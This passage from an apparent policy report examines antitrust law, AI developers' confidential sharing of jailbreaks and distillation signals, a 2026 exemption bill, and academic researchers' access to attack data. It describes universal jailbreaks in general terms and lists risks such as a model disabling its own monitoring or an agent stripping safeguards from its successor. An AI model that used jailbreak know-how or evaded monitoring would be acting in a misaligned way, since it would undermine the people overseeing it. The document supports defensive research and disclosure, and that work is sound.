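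The accounts are compatible if the companies have been cautiously sharing signs of distillation without planning a joint response. A lawyer could sensibly draw the line between those two activities. If Company A tells Company B that certain accounts look suspicious, and B investigates and bans them, B has made its own decision. If A, B and C agree not to serve a particular customer, they have jointly refused to deal with it. If they agree to limit how many prompts anyone can send, they have restricted what honest customers can buy.

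The customer may also be a competitor with a cheaper model, which would give the developers both a commercial and a security reason to shut it out. This combination raises suspicion under antitrust law. A court would want evidence that the customer was really copying, and might ask why each developer couldn't ban it independently after seeing that evidence.

It is hard to tell how much the lack of a joint response has mattered. According to Schnabel and Crane, Meserole testified that the lead of American models over foreign ones had fallen from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities between closed and open-weight models had narrowed less, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of distillation from that of the trailing developers' own research.

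### Guidance from the agencies

The government dealt with a similar problem in 2014, when the DOJ and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a joint statement, quoted in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), saying that such sharing was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition". They reasoned that threat information is usually very technical and very different from prices, output or business plans.

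That reasoning applies well to information about a jailbreak but poorly to an agreement on release dates, since a release date is a business plan. The statement also only described how two agencies would use their powers. It didn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and Congress added the exemption in the 2015 Act twenty months later.

The agencies gave more general advice in their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, published in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak warned in her dissent that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark". Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, also dissented.

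The guidelines had included a safety zone, a promise that the agencies would leave companies alone if their combined market share was no more than 20%, though it never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The Forum's members would almost certainly have been too large to qualify, so they lost only an explanation of how the agencies think. Small developers that wanted to pool their findings may have lost the safety zone as well.

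The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. ICLE asked them to restore the 20% zone, add a 25% zone for joint research and create a safe harbour for exchanging cybersecurity threat intelligence. Schnabel and Crane list several other organisations that asked for guidance on AI security, including RAND. The agencies had issued no such guidance when Schnabel and Crane wrote, after the bill was introduced in July. In September, Stanley Woodward, head of the DOJ's antitrust division, was reportedly considering issuing it.

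A company can also request a business review letter from the DOJ or an advisory opinion from the FTC on a particular plan. Schnabel and Crane object that these often take months, which is far too slow for an unrepaired jailbreak. But Singh points out that the DOJ issued several letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Forum also wouldn't need a new letter for every finding, since it could ask once about its procedure for sharing jailbreaks and once about a joint response to distillation. It hasn't announced making either request.

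Another possibility is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees rule-of-reason review for qualifying joint research and can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. Schnabel and Crane reply that the law's notification process suits formal contracts, but researchers often need to contact each other quickly and informally. They could both be right, since the process may suit the Forum, which has a formal agreement, but not engineers who compare notes without one. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint delay.

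### Whether companies need an exemption

Felstead mainly argues that legal uncertainty will scare companies under commercial pressure away from safety collaborations, though he accepts that most of these might survive a legal challenge. Schnabel and Crane describe how this happens inside a company. A researcher who wants to call a counterpart at a rival has to ask a lawyer, the lawyer needs time to study the facts, and the researcher gives up. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may give up sooner.

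Several current and former officials dispute the need for an exemption, Mondaq reports. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Woodward also thinks the existing framework is sufficient, and has offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, says existing law can deal with dangerous products. Her successor, Ferguson, worries about the companies' motives and says that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep out new competitors.

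OpenAI didn't ask for an exemption either. According to NDTV Profit, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He compared this work to airlines' cooperation on safety. His remark weakens the claim that every leading developer feels blocked, though he may have been thinking of less risky work than a joint response to distillation.

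The officials and Felstead disagree less than it seems, because the officials are mostly describing what the law forbids and Felstead is describing what lawyers fear. It is harder to tell how much useful sharing that fear has prevented. The Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks since 2025 under an agreement that their lawyers spent a year preparing, so antitrust law may have delayed that exchange but didn't prevent it.

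Other evidence is weaker. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in 2025 because they feared regulators. ICLE repeats the point in arguing for clearer rules, but it cites his article and adds no new evidence. The companies also had an obvious reason to keep their unreleased models secret from a competitor. Schnabel and Crane also rely partly on off-the-record remarks by developers' employees. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries limit cooperation too, and a company that doesn't want to share has an incentive to blame legal advice.

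Meserole's testimony is the best evidence of a real obstacle because he runs the channel and named a specific conversation that hadn't taken place. It supports the case for clear guidance on distillation, but it doesn't show that companies need an exemption to send each other jailbreaks, which they already do.

### The 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, with a companion bill in the House. The act would protect companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit AI development or release to reduce those risks.

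The examples in the second column are illustrations and don't come from the bill.

| Covered risk | A finding that might qualify |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation one of them controls, steals, distils or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Signs that a state-controlled developer is copying a model |
| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak that yields expert advice on a pathogen |
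| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health or safety | A way to hijack an agent that runs a water plant |
| AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down | A model that disables its own monitoring |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms | An agent that removes safeguards while training its successor |
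| Unauthorised access to AI creates a substantial risk of any of these harms, or benefits one of the four countries | A flaw that lets an intruder copy a model's weights |

The second row would settle the biological jailbreak's status under antitrust law, which the 2015 Act leaves doubtful. An email assistant that hides a deadline would probably remain outside the bill. The 2015 Act probably already covers many attacks that hijack an agent, so the sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), goes too far when it claims that AI threat-sharing has no protection equivalent to the existing law on cyber threats.

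The protection is an affirmative defence, so the company claiming it would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose, so a company wouldn't lose its defence just because the exchange also pleased its investors.

Recipients must also use the material for security and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. Suppose Company A sends Company B a jailbreak with long transcripts, and B's product team studies them to improve its coding model. B would lose its protection, though A would presumably keep its own if it had acted in good faith. If only B's safety team had opened the files, a log showing this would help B keep its protection.

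Because the company has to prove its defence, it could still be sued and have to pay to defend itself. In the earlier example, the bill might reduce the chance of losing from 1 in 200 to almost nothing, but a plaintiff could still demand documents and question engineers. The bill deals only with antitrust law, so it wouldn't stop a hospital from suing a developer for failing to fix a known weakness, or an export control official from restricting the model. It also wouldn't bind competition authorities in Europe, where all the Forum's members do business.

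The bill's protection for sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. A group that refused to admit a start-up therefore couldn't rely on the protection if a court found the refusal to be a boycott. A company that told a rival its own release date would have to show why security required the disclosure. Information about a jailbreak or a safeguard's design would qualify much more easily, provided it concerned one of the six risks the bill covers.

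### Agreements to slow down

The bill's protection for joint delays is much more controversial, because it covers conduct that existing law may treat as illegal per se. Felstead considers four versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers pause work on a model that shows dangerous capabilities. There is little antitrust risk if each developer decides independently to pause, but considerable risk if they sign a contract to pause together.

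In the third version, each developer makes its own agreement with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor finds a dangerous capability in anyone's model. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so this may also be an illegal restriction on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the companies an argument that the rule of reason applies. The fourth version is a legal requirement to pause, and obeying it wouldn't violate antitrust law.

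Schnabel and Crane give a plausible reason for wanting an agreement. Suppose three companies have equally capable new models and could limit access to trusted partners for the first 90 days. If only two do this, a Chinese developer can start copying the third company's model on the first day. The two careful companies lose sales for 90 days without delaying the copying. If all three take part, they might delay it by up to 90 days.

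But every honest customer would also wait 90 days for all three models. Companies already selling older models would face less competition in the meantime, and a start-up that joined the agreement might run out of money before it could launch. The per se rule exists to prevent this sort of harm, even if the companies sincerely want to delay the copying.

The bill tries to control the danger by requiring companies to notify the head of the DOJ's antitrust division in writing before they begin a joint delay. The notice must describe the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill does not require the department's approval, set a waiting period or limit how long the delay can last. The notice is exempt from public-records requests, so customers might never learn why the models were delayed. Felstead had suggested that any exemption for output restrictions should be transparent, time-limited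 and open to review. The bill provides for some review, but not for transparency or a time limit.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop a sincere agreement if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A delay might increase those risks if it kept a useful defensive tool from hospitals while foreign attackers already had something similar. Both powers depend on the government noticing the problem and wanting to act.

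The list of forbidden conduct, which includes price-fixing and boycotts, also applies only to the bill's protection for sharing information, although Senator Banks' office describes these prohibitions as guardrails on the legislation in general. A court might well still interpret the protection for delays narrowly, since the companies must prove that reducing risk was their exclusive purpose.

Gail Slater, who led the DOJ's antitrust division in 2025, supports the bill. She said that information sharing between rivals can endanger competition, but that the bill's exemption is well crafted to minimise this concern. Google also endorsed the bill, and was the only Forum member listed as a supporter in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

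Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had gone further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown in development. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lehane, because OpenAI may not have been among those companies and he was discussing safety work in general. But it makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand, because an agreement on how fast everyone may develop AI would protect the leading companies from new rivals much better than exchanging jailbreaks would.

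Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the government should regulate the most advanced models directly, before release. A regulator could set the same 90-day limit for every developer without the developers having to agree among themselves, and it would have to justify the rule publicly. That seems a better way to arrange a delay than a confidential agreement between competitors, although Congress would first have to pass a law, and an agreement could begin much sooner.

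Congress could also split the bill in two, protecting technical sharing now, with the internal controls and the ban on boycotts, and leaving delays to a separate law. Schnabel and Crane would object that staged releases are among the most useful responses to distillation. But sharing information about suspicious accounts has much less potential for abuse than delays do, and lawmakers could approve it without deciding who should control the pace of AI development.

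### The bill's uncertain place in defence legislation

The bill's best chance of passing in 2026 was as part of the annual defence bill. NDTV Profit reported in mid-September, citing one unnamed person, that Congress had added it to that legislation. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Neither report establishes that the exemption will be in the final text.

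The House passed its version of the FY 2027 NDAA on 22 July, the day before Schiff and Banks introduced their bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The exemption was therefore more likely to be in the Senate's version, which had stalled on 14 July when Democrats, for reasons unrelated to AI, voted against starting debate.

The exemption and the long-term renewal of the 2015 Act now both depend largely on negotiations over the final defence bill. Senator Tim Kaine expected lawmakers to settle that bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

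## What closed sharing means for academic defenders

Legal protection would make it easier for companies to share findings with each other, but it wouldn't give anyone outside a channel the right to see them. Those outsiders include academic defenders, meaning university and other independent researchers who study attacks to build or test safeguards. University researchers led the 2023 work on jailbreaks that transfer between companies' models, so some of the knowledge now shared through closed channels probably came from them.

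### The exclusion argument

The argument that closed sharing harms academic defenders has three premises: independent defence work needs realistic attack data, closed channels hold data unavailable elsewhere, and outsiders get no adequate substitute.

Realistic data matters most for testing a safeguard. In a hypothetical example, a researcher's classifier catches 98% of the jailbreaks in a public collection, but 40% of attackers' attempts now use newer methods. If the classifier catches half of those and 98% of the rest, the researcher will report a miss rate of 2% when the true rate is about 21%. Old prompts are good enough for some other research, such as a study of how a small open model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

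Outsiders may still be able to get the data. JailbreakBench, which academic researchers released in 2024, includes a public repository of jailbreak prompts. Researchers can also make their own attacks. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. A competent university group could therefore probably rediscover many of the prompts in a Forum member's repository.

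Some closed data is much harder to replace. Developers can see what real attackers try against their products. Government testers have worked with unprotected models and classifier scores, and government weapons specialists can judge whether an answer is dangerous. A university group can't recreate any of this by working harder. It also can't learn which attacks several developers have encountered independently, which would help it decide what to defend against first.

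Later publication only partly substitutes for confidential sharing, because it tends to give outsiders a description of the finding without the artifacts, as with the weaknesses that government testers found in 2025. The Forum has not published its test sets on dual-use prompts. The sponsors of the 2025 red-teaming competition received its full attack dataset, while other researchers had to rely mainly on the published analysis.

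The argument also assumes that researchers would have had the data if the channel didn't exist. Developers would probably have kept many of these attacks to themselves. Sharing those attacks confidentially takes nothing away from academics, although it widens the gap between them and the companies' own safety teams. Academics lose data only when confidential sharing replaces publication, and nobody has measured how often that happens. A first step would be to compare how many jailbreaks Forum members published before and after they signed their agreement in March 2025.

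Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, show confidential reporting replacing publication more clearly than the Forum's channel does. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, participants in Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's equivalent puts all prompts, responses and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. An outsider who might have published the attack has instead agreed to keep it confidential, with no set end date.

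### Building, checking and reproducing

The harm to researchers depends on what they are trying to do. Those who build safeguards are harmed the least, because they can combine public prompts with attacks of their own. Their main problem is that their test sets go out of date, as in the classifier example. This problem also affects people who never use a Forum member's product, since smaller companies and users of open-weight models often depend on safeguards that academics have published.

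Researchers who want to check a developer's claims are in a worse position. In 2024, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) noted that developers cited internal red-teaming to advertise their systems as safe, but didn't release evaluations that others could reproduce. Similarly, Anthropic reported a success rate of over 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier, but researchers can't test that figure without the technique in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris could examine that report only because Anthropic chose to show it to her.

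An outsider can still disprove a claim that a product is unbreakable by breaking the product once. A success rate is much harder to check, because it depends on which attacks the developer counted. If one company tests its model on 1,000 old prompts and another on 1,000 new ones, the first may report a better score even if its model is weaker.

Reproducing a result requires the exact prompts, model version and settings. Under closed sharing, academics don't get the prompts, but publishing them wouldn't be enough, because developers update and retire hosted models. Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the 2023 attacks on the original version of GPT-3.5 unless the company makes that version available. A researcher who receives a prompt two years late may be able to use it in a new test set but not to confirm that it ever worked.

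### Two kinds of safe harbour

Researchers who make their own attacks are constrained by developers' terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies to promise two protections, known as safe harbours. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would stop a company from closing the researcher's account for the same work. The proposal's most important condition was that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

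More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The developers already had researcher access programmes, but a Stanford HAI policy brief called their practices inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers could apply and wait without getting a reply, or start work without approval and risk losing their accounts.

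The closest thing to general adoption came on 20 January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched a safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne wanted to build on its earlier safe harbour for software research and a change in policy at the US Department of Justice. The new safe harbour covers tests for unintended outputs and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also meets the 2024 condition on good faith. Under HackerOne's guidance, an organisation shouldn't decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith, and can't remove the protection retroactively.

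Each organisation chooses whether to adopt the text, and adopting it doesn't change which products or flaws its programme covers. The promise binds only the organisation that makes it, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on five companies' models needs a promise from all five. HackerOne's guidance is mainly about legal action, so it is less clear that an automated system would leave the researcher's account open.

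### A standard report and a centre to route it

Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) made legal protection part of a larger proposal. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, where participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

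Suppose a doctoral student finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models. Under the proposal, she would fill in one standard report on the models she tested and how to reproduce the failure. A safe harbour would protect her both while she did the work and when she reported it. A coordination centre would then pass the report to every affected developer, including any whose models she hadn't tested. Myers, writing for Stanford, reported that the team was discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

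The proposal uses the term "flaws" because "vulnerability", the usual term in software security, is too narrow. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure process to cover problems beyond security. Flaws include any behaviour that breaks a stated or implied safety policy. The student could therefore report a jailbreak that produces dangerous biological advice without having to show a threat to a computer system, which is the difficulty with the 2015 Act.

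The researchers have since built much of the reporting system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool designed with advice from 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. The student would first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool does not accept because even possessing it can be a crime. She would then have to fill in only six fields, though she could fill in up to 30. The tool turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models she names. She decides who gets the file, and the tool doesn't keep a copy by default, so there is no central store of unrepaired jailbreaks for an attacker to steal.

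Reporting a flaw to many organisations at once would save a good deal of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But when they released their reporting tool on 1 July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

FLARE-AI is connected to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC staff can review a FLARE-AI report, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and arrange disclosure with the companies affected. This is close to the centre that the 2025 paper proposed, though CERT/CC can't force a developer to cooperate. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the reporting platform CERT/CC uses is also the core of Gold Eagle, the US government's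 clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. After the events of June, developers may want to know which reports on that platform officials can read.

### What developers have adopted

Most AI companies fell far short of the proposal in 2025. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. It found that 36% had no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that dealt with particular AI flaws, 71% included prompt injection in their scope, but only 27% included jailbreaking. Companies seem to make much the same distinction as the 2015 Act, which covers hijacked agents more clearly than forbidden answers.

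The leading developers also differ in how they handle jailbreak reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on buttons in its products that let users report a response but not explain the jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including a redacted answer about a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. That is one person's experience, but it is worrying because he used the address xAI had told researchers to use.

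Anthropic has come closest to the proposal in cybersecurity, where it recently opened a programme that lets anyone report jailbreaks of Fable 5 without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme doesn't pay them, and biological and chemical jailbreaks remain under the stricter rules. Some difference in the rules is justified, because a leaked jailbreak that helps with a biological or chemical weapon could do irreversible harm. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think outside pressure explains the difference better than severity does, since the programme followed the US government's action against Fable 5.

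None of this guarantees researchers anything in return. The student can send her jailbreak to five companies, which may fix their models, add her prompts to their private test sets and exchange better versions through the Forum. They don't have to tell her whether the fix worked or show her related attacks. The proposal's legal protection covers what she does and sends, but gives her no right to see what the companies already know.

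CERT/CC can help academic defenders because it publishes notes on vulnerabilities and assigns them public identification numbers. Other researchers could learn from a note that the flaw existed and which products it affected, though they might still lack the prompts. A bounty under an NDA provides no such public record.

Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The Forum's claim that its members exchange jailbreaks could still be true, because any such exchange is confidential. The student therefore can't tell whether her report reached the other developers. Under a strict NDA she may not be free to tell them herself, so the safety of their users could depend on whether the first company passes it on.

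### The terrorist-content database

Technology companies have faced a similar dispute. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose founding companies include Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, runs a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist and violent extremist material. When a member finds such a video, image or document, it adds the hash to the database and labels the kind of content and the group behind it. Other members compare uploads to their services with these hashes. Some hashes match only identical files, while others also match close copies, such as a resized video. Members don't share user data, and each decides what to do about a match.

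Only member companies can use the database. Governments have no access, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*. GIFCT had 33 members in 2024, according to its *Our Impact in 2024* (2025).

In a 2020 essay, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements like this "content cartels". She accepted that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, but warned that doing so without outside scrutiny gives a few large companies even more power over what people can say. If one company wrongly labels a human rights group's footage of an attack as propaganda, every member that trusts the label may remove the footage, and the group will have no way to learn which company made the mistake. A small platform may accept the label because it has nobody to check it.

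GIFCT has changed a good deal, though some changes began before Douek wrote. It became an independent non-profit, commissioned a human rights assessment and now publishes annual transparency reports. Civil society groups hold a majority on the committee that advises its board. Members can dispute a label through a feedback system. The database at first covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list, but GIFCT has since added attackers' manifestos and recordings of their violence, partly to reduce a bias towards Islamist material. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT also planned to adopt outside recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025.

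Throughout these reforms, GIFCT kept the database closed to academics. It funds a research network, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes academics' work, and it invites them to join working groups. GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* emphasises the need to route researchers' findings to the right people. Academics therefore have some influence over the rules and a way to send in findings, but they can't examine the database for errors.

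The Frontier Model Forum could copy GIFCT's advisory committee and transparency reports fairly easily, but its data is different. GIFCT's database holds hashes, which nobody can practically turn back into videos, so a researcher could learn little from the hashes alone. Attackers can reword a jailbreak until it no longer matches a fingerprint, so a defender needs the text itself to train a classifier. A jailbreak repository is therefore more useful to an academic than GIFCT's database, and more dangerous if it leaks.

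Douek's worry about shared mistakes applies more directly to the Forum's work on dual-use prompts. If a common test set labels an ordinary question about viruses as dangerous, several companies may train their models to refuse it. Switching to a competitor then wouldn't help a university biologist. Outside biologists could review the harmless questions in the set, which carry much less risk than the jailbreaks, and catch such errors before they spread.

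### Publication and the speed of repair

Besides informing outsiders, publication might make developers repair their products sooner. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, and estimated that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. If vendors had a 1% chance each day of repairing a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. If disclosure raised that chance to 2.5%, half would still be open after about 27 days.

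Any estimate of how disclosure affects vendors depends on separating its effect from the kind of flaw disclosed. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted 2001 to 2003 data from Arora and colleagues and found that vendors took longer to fix publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. Its explanation is that researchers tended to report the most serious flaws privately and vendors gave those priority.

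The blog then fitted a statistical model that accounted for severity and concluded that private flaws took about 35% longer to repair, in line with Arora and colleagues. That conclusion looks mistaken, because a positive coefficient in this kind of model means a faster repair, and the coefficient for private reports is positive on average. If the post describes its data correctly, private flaws were repaired at a rate about 35% higher. At average severity, the estimate also changes direction between 2001 and 2003, and the model explains little of the variation. The re-analysis therefore doesn't support the original finding, but it is too weak to overturn it.

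Neither analysis isolates the effect of knowing that publication is coming. A vendor that hurries to beat a deadline repairs the flaw while it is still private, so it counts in the data as a quick private repair. A simple comparison of public and private flaws would therefore miss the benefit of the deadline, or even make secrecy look better.

A single deadline also works less well when a flaw affects several companies. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied such flaws in software and found a median gap of 35 days between the first and last companies' repairs. In some cases the gap was more than a year. If the finder publishes once the first company has fixed the flaw, attackers can use the information against the others, but waiting for the slowest lets one careless company delay publication for everyone.

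Publishing soon after a repair is safer for hosted AI models than for ordinary software. Every user gets the repaired model at once, whereas ordinary software can remain vulnerable for months because customers don't install updates. But the repair may block only the reported prompt and leave the method working, and developers can't repair copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, however long researchers wait to publish.

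Developers and researchers disagree about how long a proper repair should take. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Each claim could be true of different jailbreaks. A reasonable rule might give developers a few weeks to block the reported attack and longer to fix the underlying weakness, with a summary due at the first deadline and the artifacts at the second. Researchers can't tell whether such deadlines are realistic while developers keep most of their repair times secret.

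### Who gets what, and when

There are several ways to give academics more than a press release and less than an unrepaired jailbreak.

| Arrangement | Who gets what | When | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-access programme | Approved applicants get accounts or free use of a model | After approval | Making one's own attacks |
| Vetted access | Named researchers get artifacts under contract | Possibly before the repair | Building safeguards |
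| Secure research environment | Vetted researchers run tests on the data but take away only checked results | Possibly before the repair | Checking claims |
| Delayed release | Everyone gets the artifacts, except the most dangerous | Some months after the repair | Building safeguards, and reproducing results if the old model still exists |
| Published summary | Everyone gets success rates, repair times and the kind of weakness | Soon after the repair | Checking claims in outline |

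OpenAI and Anthropic have both given selected researchers free credits to use their models. The credits help university groups that can't afford millions of test prompts, but they don't give those groups the attacks that others have found. The developer also chooses who takes part, which could make researchers reluctant to publish unflattering findings.

Vetted access would do more for people who build safeguards. Bug bounties already vet participants, but information flows mainly to the company. Users of the forum Hacker News complained about this in response to OpenAI's 2026 bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and one with relevant interests wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest a narrower NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay,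 and tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would be a modest concession, since companies could still keep the dangerous material confidential.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions building other secure channels with industry, governments and "relevant stakeholders", a phrase that could include universities and so allow vetted access for academic defenders. A sensible pilot might give a few research groups the dual-use test sets first, since these are probably less dangerous than working jailbreaks and academic biologists could help to correct them.

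In a secure research environment, the host runs a researcher's program on confidential data without showing her the data. Statistics agencies use this method for tax and health records. A researcher could submit a new classifier, and the host would run it on 2,000 confidential attacks and 2,000 harmless requests. She would get back the detection rate for each kind of attack and the share of harmless requests that the classifier flagged. The host would have to limit the number of tests, because someone who could run thousands might work out what the attacks contained. She also would not learn why her classifier failed, though the host could write harmless paraphrases of some attacks it missed.

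UK AISI and CAISI would be natural hosts for the environment, as they don't sell models and already hold every attack from the second red-teaming competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Researchers could compare several companies' safeguards on the same hidden attacks, if the companies agreed. If a developer ran the environment, outsiders would have to trust it not to leave out attacks that its own model failed to stop.

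The EU requires companies in another field to give vetted researchers some access to their data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to use the Digital Services Act to request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Requests go through a regulator, so a platform can't simply ignore a researcher who criticizes it. The law wasn't written for jailbreak repositories, and a version that covered them would need much stricter security.

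In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which organisations could learn confidentially from each other's AI security incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and that the exchange would also take reports of near misses and misbehaving agents. The Open Secure AI Alliance would analyse the reports and notify the parties concerned. Because the consultation is public, academics can ask for access to the analysis before the rules are settled.

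Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to combine several of these arrangements. It would accept jailbreaks from vetted outsiders all year, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited delay for repairs, the finder could publish with credit and receive payment from a developer-funded pool. The clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks received for each model, their severity and the repair times. Those figures would help researchers who check claims more than those who build classifiers, who would still need the prompts. Because the developers would be paying for a body that publishes their failures, it would need a guaranteed budget or some public money to stay independent.

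Delayed release is simpler to run, but its timing matters. If a developer withholds an attack for 18 months but retires the affected model after 12, researchers can't reproduce the result when it is published. The developer could prevent this by keeping the old model available to vetted researchers for a few months after releasing the prompts. It would have good reason to limit access to people who agree to use the model only for this work, since running an obsolete model costs money and its weaknesses would be public by then.
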